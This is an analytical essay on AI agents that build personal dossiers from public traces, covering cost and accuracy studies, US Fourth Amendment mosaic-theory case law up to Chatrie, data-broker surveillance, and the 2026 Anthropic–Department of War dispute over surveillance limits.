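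The volunteers also estimated that a person would need a median of 30 hours to produce something comparable, and 12% doubted that a specialist could do it at all. A Chinese press account, 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), says 30 hours at the investigators' rates would cost about $2,200, or 22 times the cost of the agent's dossier. But most people don't know how quickly a professional can find their address, so this comparison reflects how impressed the volunteers were.

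#### The agent against professional investigators

The comparison with real investigators is better evidence. Antipov reports that the researchers hired three investigators, at an average of $72 an hour, to answer 88 questions about the family, relationships, home addresses and other personal details of seven of the volunteers. The investigators could use their usual tools, including paid databases and AI services.

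They took about four hours per investigation and answered 55% of the questions correctly. The agent reached the same score for $16, and when it had more to spend, it reached 78%. There were about 13 questions per person, which gives these approximate costs:

| Who searched | Cost per person | Questions right | Cost per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | $284 | 55% | $41 |
| Agent, small budget | $16 | 55% | $2.30 |
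| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% | $7 |

The agent's later answers cost more than its earlier ones. Raising its score from 55% to 78% cost another $54 per person, or about $19 for each additional right answer. That is still less than half the investigators' average cost per answer.

In their abstract, Paleka and colleagues cautiously describe the main result as matching professional investigators at 18 times lower cost. The 78% figure is more striking but harder to interpret. The agent answered 15 questions that none of the investigators did, but the investigators stopped after about four hours and might have found more with another day. The test also included only seven people, so a single unusual volunteer makes a large difference. The gap between 55% and 78% is about 20 questions, and one volunteer accounts for about 13.

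The investigators also worked under restrictions. They could not interview witnesses, visit places or use certain offline sources. An investigator who wanted to know whether Carol lived in a certain street would normally go there or telephone a neighbour. They could use AI, however, so the 55% reflects what a professional with modern tools, including AI, can do from a desk in half a day. That is probably the right comparison for someone deciding whether to hire an investigator.

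These costs can replace the invented ones in the example of the town of 30,000 people, where a fraudster could expect to make £6 from Carol. If investigating one person costs $284 (somewhat over £200), he would investigate only the 20 richest targets. At $16 (about £12), he would investigate 2,020 people, but still not Carol. At the $3 that Chen and colleagues report, he would investigate her too. Their figure is for academics, though, and a search for someone with less public information might take longer and find less.

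#### How often the dossiers were wrong

Almost 97% of the volunteers who completed the questionnaire found at least one error in their dossier. But when the researchers examined the dossiers of 20 volunteers in detail, only about 3% of the claims were false, according to Antipov, and the researchers couldn't determine whether another 2% or so were true.

These figures are consistent because the dossiers are long. If 3% of claims are false and the errors fall at random, a dossier with n claims has a 1 − 0.97ⁿ chance of containing at least one error. With 115 claims, that chance is 97%. A text of 12,800 words could easily contain several hundred claims, and with 300 it would have about nine false ones.

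Most of these false claims would be harmless. In one dossier, the agent mistook a family cat's Facebook page for the profile of the volunteer's sister. But the agent also wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, and the volunteer thought such an accusation could end a career. 爱范儿 reports that 13% of the false statements assessed could have done major harm. If that share held for a dossier with nine false claims, about one of them could do major harm.

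The agent checks its sources against each other fairly well, and when the researchers planted false clues online about one volunteer, it detected the deception. Its mistakes are therefore hard for a reader to spot, because they appear among hundreds of claims that are correct and often well supported. A stranger who has confirmed 20 of those claims has little reason to doubt the next.

When asked whether AI assistants should carry out profiling tasks, 42% of the volunteers said they should usually refuse and 14% said they should usually help. The volunteers had agreed to let an agent profile them, so the general public may well be less tolerant. Paleka and colleagues have not released the agent's implementation.

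### Who took part, and who didn't

The named subjects of these experiments were mostly people who were easy for an agent to investigate and didn't mind being investigated. Hacker News users who link to their LinkedIn pages and computer scientists with long publication lists have far more information about themselves online than most people. An agent that identifies 67% of those Hacker News users would presumably identify a smaller share of the general population. It is unclear how much smaller, because researchers can only score an agent on people whose identities they can confirm, and those people tend to be easy to identify.

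Requiring consent, however, probably made the results understate harm. A woman hiding from a former husband, or a man whose employer doesn't know about his conviction, is unlikely to let researchers compile everything about them in one file. Of the volunteers, 27% saw a high potential for harm, but the people most like these two had good reason not to volunteer. About 50 of the 140 volunteers did not complete the questionnaire, and they may have been more alarmed than the rest or less interested.

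The experiments compare agents with strangers who are paid by the hour and search only online, and the savings they report apply to that kind of searcher. Chen and colleagues' experts spent 18 minutes on each person, and Paleka and colleagues' investigators spent about four hours. An abuser who has weeks to spare and already knows his victim's friends, habits and handwriting is a more dangerous searcher. An agent might add a great deal to what he can do, or fairly little.

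None of the studies measured what happens to people afterwards. The researchers counted facts, names, dollars and errors, and Paleka and colleagues asked volunteers to estimate how much harm the information could do. It would be unethical to test those estimates by giving a dossier to someone who meant to misuse it and watching what he did. The volunteer with the overlapping relationships learned what the agent had found from a research team, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened if the partner had paid about $100 for the dossier instead.

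## The mosaic theory in American constitutional law

The stranger who combined Carol's traces is a private person, but a police officer could use the same agent. In the United States, the main constitutional limit on that officer is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". It restricts him only if what he does counts as a search. In that case he generally needs a warrant, so he must first convince a judge that he will probably find evidence of a crime.

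The mosaic theory holds that courts must judge pieces of information that are harmless alone by what they reveal together. Under this theory, reading a great many public web pages might be a search, even though reading one is not. Criminal defendants now rely on this argument, which the government first used to keep its own records secret.

### The government's version

In the 1970s, opponents of the Vietnam War sued the National Security Agency, accusing it of intercepting their messages. The agency refused to say whether it had. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted the refusal. The judges compared modern intelligence work to building a mosaic from thousands of scraps. A foreign analyst who learned whose messages the agency had intercepted might combine that with other facts and work out which channels it was monitoring. Without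 the agency's answer, the protesters could not prove that it had intercepted their messages, and they lost.

The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Two people had used the Freedom of Information Act to request the names of the researchers and institutions behind MKULTRA, a CIA programme that included experiments on mind control. The Court let the agency withhold the researchers' names. It also let the agency withhold the institutions' names, because someone who knew the institution might work out who the researcher was.

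In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) separates two uses of the theory that these cases conflate. The theory is uncontroversial as a description of the world, but lawyers usually offer it as an argument for doing something, such as withholding a document. That argument needs further premises, for instance that somebody hostile has the other pieces and that the finished picture matters.

David Pozen criticized how federal agencies used the theory in a 2005 Yale Law Journal note, *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*. He found that they had used it more aggressively since the attacks of September 2001. He accepted that the theory was essentially valid, but objected that agencies made claims under it that nobody could falsify. An official who says that a harmless-looking record might complete someone's mosaic does not have to name the other pieces, and a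 judge can't rule out that they exist. Pozen wanted judges to scrutinize such claims much more closely.

### From one journey to a month of them

The cases about police surveillance start from *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which FBI agents attached a microphone to the outside of a phone booth. The Supreme Court held that this was a search even though the agents never entered the booth. Since then, a search has included any government intrusion on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

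In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers hid a radio beeper in a drum of chloroform and followed its signal from Minnesota to a cabin in Wisconsin, where they found a drug laboratory. All nine justices agreed that following the beeper was not a search. Anyone beside the road could have seen the car go by, so the driver had no reasonable expectation of privacy in where he went. The defendant objected that this rule would let police watch any citizen around the clock. The Court answered that if "dragnet-type" practices ever appeared, different constitutional principles might apply.

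*Knotts* fits what the law professor Orin Kerr (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, calls the sequential approach. Judges consider each step of an investigation separately and decide whether it was a search. For example, if an officer moves a stereo to see its serial number and then writes the number down, a court treats the moving and the writing as separate acts. If no single step is a search, the investigation as a whole is not a search, however many steps it includes.

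The D.C. Circuit departed from this in *United States v. Maynard* (2010). Investigators suspected Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner, of running a cocaine ring. They got a warrant to put a GPS tracker on his wife's Jeep, but attached it a day after the warrant expired and outside the district it covered. Over 28 days the tracker produced more than 2,000 pages of location data, which helped prosecutors tie Jones to a house containing 97 kilograms of cocaine and $850,000 in cash.

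A panel of three judges reversed his conviction. Judge Douglas Ginsburg gave two reasons why Jones's journeys over 28 days were not public as a whole, even though each one was. The first was that many strangers might see Jones on one trip, but the chance that any stranger would see all of them was "essentially nil". The second was that the whole reveals more than its parts. In an example much like the two coins, he wrote that an observer learns little about a woman from a single visit to a gynaecologist, but learns more if she goes to a baby shop a few weeks later.

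Ginsburg cited the Supreme Court's decision on Charles Medico's rap sheet. He also used the government's own argument against it by quoting *Sims* and comparing his reasoning to the mosaic theory that the government often invoked in national security cases, as emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* points out.

The case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Jones* (2012). All nine justices ruled for Jones, but Justice Scalia's majority opinion avoided the mosaic theory. Scalia held that the police had conducted a search by physically attaching a device to the Jeep to gather information.

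Justice Alito, writing for four justices, thought the attachment was irrelevant. Before computers, following a car for weeks was so difficult and costly that police rarely did it, so people could reasonably expect that nobody was cataloguing their every movement. He therefore thought that short-term tracking on public roads was acceptable but that long-term tracking, for most offences, was a search. He did not say exactly when tracking became a search, only that four weeks was surely too long. Justice Sotomayor joined Scalia's opinion but wrote separately that even short-term tracking can reveal someone's politics, religion and sex life. She would ask whether people reasonably expect the police to record and aggregate their movements. Kerr counted her with Alito's four and concluded that five justices were ready to adopt some form of the mosaic theory.

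### Records held by someone else

Police often don't need a tracker, because a company already has the data. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose constitutional protection for information they give to others. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a customer's bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to the phone numbers a person dialled in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). The justices reasoned that anyone who tells a business something takes the risk that the business will tell the police.

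The Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of robberies at electronics shops had obtained records of which phone masts Timothy Carpenter's phone had used. One company supplied 127 days of records, averaging 101 locations a day. The Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining the records was a search. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements". He declined to apply the third-party doctrine because these records reveal far more than dialled numbers do and because nobody can take part in modern life without generating them. The Court held that obtaining seven days of records was a search and left open whether obtaining fewer would be.

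The government also argued that the records were too imprecise to matter because they placed the phone only within an area of up to four square miles. Officers had to infer where Carpenter had been. Roberts replied that the need for an inference does not exempt a search from the Fourth Amendment. Officers could combine the records with other information and deduce a detailed log of his movements. Even Mainz could accept this if the police had no right to the records.

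In 2020, Baltimore hired a company to fly planes over the city in daylight and photograph about 90% of it once a second. Each person appeared as a single dot. The company kept the pictures for 45 days, and its analysts traced dots to and from crime scenes. A community group called Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle sued, and in 2021 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, ruled 8 to 7 that using the pictures was a search.

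No single photograph revealed anything about a person, and each dot's trail ended at nightfall. But Chief Judge Gregory reasoned that police could match the dots with street cameras and number-plate readers, and could see which house a dot left in the morning. He noted that a few points are often enough to identify a person, much as de Montjoye's team had found with phone records. Judge Wilkinson, dissenting, objected that the planes captured only short, public trips, and that the ruling took a useful tool from a city with a very high murder rate. Baltimore's case is the closest of these to a dossier compiled by an AI agent, because the harm depended on combining sources the police already had.

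### Kerr's objections

Tokson (2020), in *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter*, illustrates the theory with a car that police track for three months, which might require a warrant although three minutes would not. Lower courts have divided over whether to accept it. Kerr thinks they should reject it, mainly because it raises questions that judges can't answer consistently:

- How long is too long? If the limit is a week, officers could ask for six days and 23 hours of records. In Kerr (2026), in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, he asks whether they could then wait a little and do it again.
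- Which methods count? Besides the tracker, investigators followed Jones in person, filmed the door of his nightclub and collected four months of his phone's locations. A court would have to decide which of these belong in the mosaic.
- How should judges group the steps? City police might follow a man for ten days and federal agents for another twenty, without either knowing about the other. It is unclear whether anyone has then conducted a search.

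Kerr expects that even if judges worked out answers, the technology would be obsolete by then, and legislators would have left the matter to the courts in the meantime. He would prefer judges to rule that certain steps are always searches, as the Supreme Court did for the hidden microphone in *Katz*.

His brief also gives a deeper reason: "The invasiveness of new facts always depends on what else we know." That dependence also made the government's secrecy claims impossible to test. In the example of the thirty coins, only the officer who picks up the last coin would have searched anybody, which seems strange.

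One reply from defenders of the theory is that judges set somewhat arbitrary limits elsewhere. For example, the Supreme Court generally gives police 48 hours to bring someone arrested without a warrant before a judge. This reply addresses how long surveillance can last before it becomes a search, but not which surveillance methods count or how to group them.

*Making the Most of US v Jones in a Surveillance Society* (Slobogin, 2012) proposes a model statute that requires police to have a stronger justification the more they intrude. It covers database searches as well as tracking. A statute can list methods and specify how to count them together, which is hard for judges deciding one case at a time. The proposal answers Kerr's practical questions well, but it would protect people only if a legislature passed it.

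Another proposal is to use machine learning to find the point at which location data becomes a mosaic. In *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin describes his work on this with Renée Hutchins, Tony Jebara and Sebastian Zimmeck. But a better model can draw more inferences from less data. If the legal limit depended on the models, it would get shorter with each better one, and an officer could hardly know what it was on a given day.

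In *A Shattered Looking Glass* (2013), the law professors David Gray and Danielle Citron accept that people can have a reasonable expectation of privacy in a quantity of information even if they have none in its parts. But because it is so hard to say how much information is too much, they would regulate any technology that makes broad, indiscriminate surveillance possible, however little of it the police use in a given case. This seems the best of the replies, since officers can know the rule in advance, and in 2026 the Supreme Court adopted something much like it.

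### Two hours in Virginia

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Cameras had recorded him apparently talking on a phone, but the police had no suspect. They obtained a "geofence" warrant, which orders a company to find the phones that were near a place at a certain time. Google's Location History service, which more than 500 million people had switched on, recorded a phone's location about every two minutes, to within 20 metres.

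Google first gave the police unnamed records of 19 users whose phones had been within 150 metres of the credit union during one hour. The police picked nine, and Google sent two hours of movements for each, including those far from the credit union. The police then picked three and received their names, including that of Okello Chatrie.

The police had a warrant, but the government argued that they hadn't needed one. The Fourth Circuit's judges split seven to seven on whether there had been a search. On 29 June 2026, six Supreme Court justices held in *Chatrie v. United States* that there had been a search.

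Justice Kagan, writing for five of them, rejected the argument that two hours reveals too little to count. Someone may want to keep a single trip to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic private, and police with a database can pick the hours that interest them. She also held that when the Amendment protects something, the protection does not depend on "the quality or quantity of information" that the police obtain. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. Finally, she pointed out that police could easily get round a time limit. If it were six hours, an officer might ask for the morning and then, half an hour later, for the afternoon.

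The government also relied on the third-party doctrine, arguing that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History. Kagan answered that Google had repeatedly urged users to turn it on, sometimes warning that their phones would not "work correctly" otherwise, without telling them how often it would record their location. Nearly everything people do on a smartphone requires agreeing to something. She compared Location History to a personal journal that happens to be stored on Google's servers.

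Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have based it on property. He wrote that the records belonged to Chatrie, as a diary would. Kagan's account of privacy did not persuade him, and he asked why an hour or two of digital tracking invades privacy when an officer following Chatrie for the same time would not.

Justice Alito dissented, and Justices Thomas and Barrett each joined part of his opinion. He thought Kagan had exchanged one line-drawing problem for another, because judges no longer have to ask how many hours of location data are too many but must now ask which kinds of data get this protection. Bank records still have none under *Miller*. Alito wondered about Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments, which can be as revealing as a map of someone's movements.

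The Court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid. Google has since moved Location History onto users' phones and says it can no longer answer such warrants. However, the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that many other apps, including Starbucks's, collect locations.

### Whether the theory survives

Kerr had asked the justices to reject the mosaic theory and to rule against Chatrie on the ground that he had opted in. They more or less rejected the theory but refused to rule against Chatrie on that ground. In a comment published by Stanford Law School, Kerr called the opinion surprising and said that people may now have more constitutional privacy on their phones than in their homes.

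The law firm Stevens & Lee, in *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, suggests that the decision may end the mosaic theory in practice. If obtaining two hours of location data is a search, nobody needs to ask whether obtaining two days of it is. That is right for phone locations, where defendants no longer need the theory because the decision gives them stronger protection.

One sentence in Kagan's opinion could do more damage to the mosaic theory. She wrote that the Court has never understood the Amendment's protections as "kicking in only once an intrusion 'goes too far'". Read literally, this rules out the theory in every case. If reading one public post isn't a search, and protection never begins at some later point, then reading ten thousand posts isn't a search either.

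But Kagan was rejecting the government's argument that information protected in bulk loses its protection in small amounts. The officer at the door has conducted a search because the rug is inside a house. That doesn't mean information about what happens outside the house can never gain protection by accumulating. She also relied on *Jones* and *Carpenter*, and repeated with approval that people don't expect the police to catalogue every movement of a car, even though each movement takes place in public.

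A prosecutor could reply that she explained *Jones* without the mosaic theory. She said the GPS tracker differed from the beeper in *Knotts* because it let police monitor a car remotely, and she didn't mention that the tracking lasted 28 days. On that reading, the cases are about powerful devices, not about accumulating information.

Even so, Kagan's argument depends a good deal on aggregation. Two hours of Chatrie's movements were protected partly because the police could choose them from a database of everywhere he had been, which she called a "virtual panopticon". She therefore considered what the data could reveal in combination, but she looked at all the data within the government's reach rather than the data it took. Gray and Citron had recommended a similar approach.

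This helps people only if a protected database exists. The Supreme Court distinguished *Knotts* partly because the beeper followed a car on public roads, whereas a phone goes indoors with its owner. Number-plate cameras record only what happens on the street, as did the planes over Baltimore. People challenging such surveillance still need the mosaic theory, and the government can now quote Kagan's sentence against them.

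### An officer's agent and public pages

Suppose Carol lived in Virginia and a detective told an agent to research her using only public pages. Under the sequential approach, this is an easy case against her, because *Katz* itself denied protection to what people knowingly expose to the public. Carol wrote only one of the five traces, but that probably doesn't help her, and even Gorsuch would have trouble calling the other four her papers.

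*Chatrie* doesn't help her much either. A shop review is nothing like a private journal, and nobody has to write shop reviews to take part in modern life. Her only real argument is the mosaic theory, and one of the two reasons in *Maynard* helps her more than the other.

The argument from likelihood is weak and getting weaker. A few years ago, there was almost no chance that a stranger would read all five pages and connect them. Now that agents can do this easily, a prosecutor could say that Carol should expect it. The Court's protection of the home could also weaken as technology spreads. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court held that pointing a thermal imager at a house was a search, but limited this to devices "not in general public use".

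The other argument does not weaken in this way, since the five pages reveal Carol's epilepsy however many people can work it out. But on its own, it would also apply to a detective who draws a conclusion from three newspaper articles. He too has learned more than any one of them contained, and nobody thinks he needs a warrant. A judge would have to explain what makes the agent different, and would soon have to answer Kerr's questions about how many pages, from which sources and over what period.

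An American court today would therefore probably find no search. Carol's case would be strongest if the agent had reconstructed several months of her movements from public photographs and tagged posts, because that would give the police roughly the record that *Carpenter* protects. Prosecutors would still answer that she or someone else had chosen to publish every piece of it.

The detective would gain no legal advantage by paying a company to run the agent for him. As Gorsuch noted in *Chatrie*, a private party who searches as the government's instrument counts as the government. But this only holds the company to the same limits as the detective, so if he may read the pages, the company may too.

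### An officer's agent and purchased data

The law is less clear if the agent also uses phone location data that police bought from a data broker. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* notes that *Chatrie* gives no guidance on such purchases, which might reveal as much as a warrant to Google, or far more, and might fall outside the Fourth Amendment altogether.

The government's best argument is that buying location records from a broker forces nobody to do anything. Kagan wrote that police intrude on privacy when they "demand" such records from a company, but a broker sells them willingly to anyone who pays. An officer may walk into a shop that is open to the public, and on this view he may also buy what it sells.

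But Kagan also described the search as the moment when police "access" the records, and she worried about a government that could look up anyone's movements at will. A subscription to a broker's database can give the government that power, without the delay of asking Google. Solove, on TeachPrivacy, finds three limits on the third-party doctrine in her opinion. The doctrine may not apply to an exhaustive chronicle of someone's life, to data that people generate by doing something indispensable, or to data they regard as their own. A broker's file of phone locations fits the first description and often the second. The third is harder to establish, because few people know that the file exists.

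The argument that buying the data is a search seems stronger. It would be odd if paying for a record of two hours of someone's movements removed the protection that applies when the police ask for the same record. But no majority of the Supreme Court has said that such a purchase is a search, and Congress has considered bills to settle the question by statute. Most other purchased data, such as shopping records, is less like phone location data, and the police could still rely on *Miller* for it.

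If a court found that the agent had conducted a search, the police would need a warrant, but that would not necessarily stop them from using the agent. Solove cites a study in which judges eventually approved 98% of warrant applications and took a median of three minutes to review each one.

### A private user's agent

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government and people acting for it, so a private person who builds a dossier on his own initiative has not conducted a search in the constitutional sense, however much he finds. If he then gives the dossier to the police unasked, they may generally read it, because officers can look at what a private person has already uncovered.

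Carol would have to sue him under state law, where judges have also tended to judge each step separately. In the 1960s, General Motors hired detectives to investigate Ralph Nader, who had criticized the safety of its cars. They questioned his acquaintances and followed him. In 1970 New York's highest court held that following Nader into a bank, closely enough to see the denominations of the bills he was withdrawing, might invade his privacy. Questioning his acquaintances did not, the court held, because anyone who confides in a friend takes the risk that the friend will repeat it. By that reasoning, Carol might win damages if the stranger shadowed her home from the library, but probably not for his reading what her brother wrote.

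## Surveillance of whole populations

A detective who researches Carol has a reason for choosing her, even if it is a poor one. If he instead told the agent to research every resident of Virginia, it would mostly profile people the police had no reason to investigate. In *Surveillance Studies* (2007), the sociologist David Lyon defines surveillance as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" that aims to influence, manage, protect or direct people. This definition excludes a neighbour who happens to see Carol cycle home, but it covers a town that logs everyone's journeys, even if the only aim is to make the roads safer.

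### When everyone has a file

Secret police who tried to watch whole countries have needed a great many people. In 1989 the East German Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff for a population of 16 million. The investigators whom Paleka and colleagues hired took about four hours per person, so covering the United States would take about 680,000 of them a year and cost about $97 billion. An agent that matched their score for $16 a person would cost about $5.5 billion. This estimate is rough because the test had only seven subjects, but it is far below the more than $100 billion the American government spends on intelligence each year.

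Police normally suspect someone and then gather facts about that person. With a file on everyone, officials can instead start with a set of facts and search for people who fit them, or start with someone they dislike and look for something to use against that person. Most people have at some point broken a rule about parking, tax or benefits, so a full enough file will often contain something officials can use.

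He can also decide on a search years after people left the traces. Suppose Britain's driver licensing agency searched such a file for signs of epilepsy. The search might catch some drivers who had hidden a seizure and could kill someone. But it would also list Carol, who obeyed the rule, and it would give people who have blackouts a reason to avoid their doctors. Carol and her brother could not have taken this search into account when they wrote their posts, because nobody had thought of it yet.

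US Customs and Border Protection already analyses drivers' travel patterns and flags "suspicious" vehicles for agents to stop and search, according to the *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing by the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT.

The officials who hold the file also know far more about the public than the public knows about them. If Carol doesn't know the file exists, she can't correct an entry or prepare for a question about it, and she may not be able to find out. In *Halkin*, the National Security Agency (NSA) used the mosaic argument to avoid telling protesters whether it had intercepted their messages.

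This imbalance is more dangerous when the file covers everyone, because that includes the judges, journalists and legislators whose job is to restrain the officials. The FBI bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms, learned of his affairs, and in 1964 sent him an anonymous letter threatening to expose them. The agent that Paleka and colleagues built uncovered a volunteer's infidelity without using listening devices.

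### Evidence that people censor themselves

Germany's constitutional judges feared in 1983 that this kind of uncertainty would keep people away from demonstrations. Much of the evidence on this comes from a single event. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, showing that the agency was collecting phone and internet records on a huge scale. Researchers could then compare what people did online before and after the disclosures.

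In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney counted the monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views fell by about 20% after June 2013, when news broke of the NSA's online surveillance. They had been rising before the news and kept declining after it, and articles on other subjects showed no similar change.

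The Boston Marathon bombing, two months before the first Snowden story, probably sent many people to these articles, so some of the fall in this study may be readers losing interest. Page counts also can't show who stopped reading, or why.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied a broader set of topics in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014), using Google's figures for 282 search terms in 11 countries. They had people rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the American government. Searches for the terms rated riskier fell after June 2013. This makes the Boston explanation less likely, but a before-and-after comparison still can't rule out that something else changed at the same time. Other behaviour changed less. Sören Preibusch found in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015) that people's interest in privacy rose only briefly, which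 is surprising if the news frightened them.

An experiment avoids the problem of timing. For *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 people an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State and asked how willing they would be to comment on it or share it. Some, chosen at random, had first read a reminder that the NSA monitors what people do online. The reminder made people less willing to speak up when they thought most others disagreed with them, but only if they considered the surveillance justified. A result found in only some participants is more likely to be a fluke, and Stoycheff measured what people said they would do rather than what they did.

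The writers' organisation PEN America surveyed its members in October 2013, and 16% of the 528 who replied said they had avoided writing or speaking about some topic because of surveillance. Writers who worried about surveillance were probably more likely to reply.

These studies make it fairly likely that some people read and say less when they learn that the state is watching, but they don't show how much less or for how long. They measured reactions to the interception of private communications. None tested how people react to learning that an agent may combine their public posts.

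People can't react to surveillance they don't know about, so a government that hides its surveillance may cause less self-censorship than one that announces it. In early 2025 the press reported that the State Department would use AI to review foreign students' social media posts and would revoke some students' visas. A student who reads that has much more to lose than a Wikipedia reader had in 2013, and so has a much stronger reason to keep quiet.

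### Buying records without a warrant

The government can buy much of the data for such a file instead of gathering it all itself. An app on someone's phone records where the phone is, perhaps to show a weather forecast or an advertisement. A data broker collects these records from many apps and sells access to them.

ACLU and CDT report that the data broker X-Mode paid developers to put its code in their apps, including a weather app and popular Muslim prayer and dating apps. X-Mode sold the data it collected to American military customers. US Special Operations Command bought access to a different product, Locate X, which lets users draw a shape on a map, see every tracked device inside it, and see where else any of those devices has been. Several military agencies have also bought "netflow" records, which can reveal what websites a person visits.

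The Supreme Court has not decided whether agencies need a warrant to buy location records. The federal statute that limits what phone and internet companies may give the government does not stop brokers from selling it similar data. In a January 2021 memorandum, the Defense Intelligence Agency said it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for purchases. The agency kept American phone locations in a separate database, which analysts could search only with its permission, and it had given that permission five times in two and a half years. That suggests some restraint, but the searches did not need approval from anyone outside the agency.

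The location data that brokers sell often has no names attached. But anyone with a library's staff rota can easily identify the owner of a phone that spends its nights in one house and its Tuesday evenings at the library's local-history desk. The ACLU and CDT warn that AI can match names to phones faster than any human, and for thousands of phones at once. A panel that advised the Director of National Intelligence was already uneasy about purchased data in 2022. It observed that no government could have made billions of people carry tracking devices, but that smartphones have had the same effect.

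Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, has campaigned for years against these purchases. His Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop agencies from buying, through brokers, many of the records they would need a court order to demand from a phone or internet company. The House passed it in 2024, but it failed in the Senate, according to Gizmodo's *Sen. Wyden Warns of Mass Surveillance Amid Pentagon’s Fight With Anthropic*. Gizmodo gave Wyden's bills little chance until Democrats held both houses of Congress and the presidency. Democrats have since won both houses, but not the presidency. Party control may matter less than Gizmodo suggested, since the House that passed the bill had a Republican majority.

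If the bill became law, it would make a file on everyone's movements much harder to assemble. An agency could still read public web pages, so the bill would do nothing to prevent a dossier like the stranger's.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, came into conflict over what AI may do with such records. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for the Department's use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic could not enforce these terms technically or see directly how the Department used the model.

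In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every AI contract include a clause of this kind. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei emailed the Department that AI enabled a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also warned that an analyst using Claude might collect more about Americans than the analyst intended.

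The Department argued mainly about who should decide. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Department had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that a Pentagon spokesman said the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was illegal anyway.

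If so, it may seem odd that the Department refused to accept a ban on it. One likely reason is that the Department did not want a company's terms to limit it at all, even in ways the law already did. The two sides may also have meant different things by "mass surveillance". An official could sincerely believe both that mass surveillance is illegal and that the Department may buy the location records of millions of Americans and have Claude analyse them. In his public statement of 26 February, Amodei gave such purchases as his example of surveillance that is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI, and a clause permitting all lawful uses would have permitted them.

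Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that Congress created for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei objected that these threats were contradictory, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

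President Trump acted before the deadline, ordering every federal agency at 3:47 p.m. to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that the law gave Hegseth no power over contractors' other work. The company also said it opposed autonomous weapons because current models are not reliable enough, and mass surveillance because it violates fundamental rights.

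Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the Department's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that this risk had grown as the company became more hostile in the press.

#### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after the Department broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply AI to the military. Axios reported in *AI's mass surveillance problem* that the agreement, as announced, did not explicitly prohibit the Department from using purchased data about Americans. In early March, after criticism, OpenAI announced additional wording that bars the Department from deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with personal information it has bought.

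This comes close to what Anthropic had asked for on surveillance. But it applies only to deliberate tracking, so it may not cover records about Americans that analysts gather while looking for someone else.

#### Two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Lin ruled mostly in its favour on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and that it should have heard the company's side first.

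She relied partly on timing. Nobody in the record had mentioned a supply chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael was still emailing Amodei about a contract and thought they were "very close". The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

The ruling was about retaliation. Lin did not decide whether the government may buy Americans' records or have an AI system assemble them, and she noted that the Department is free to choose a different supplier. Guariglia (2026) points out in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that she also left open whether a company's limits on how others use its technology are protected speech.

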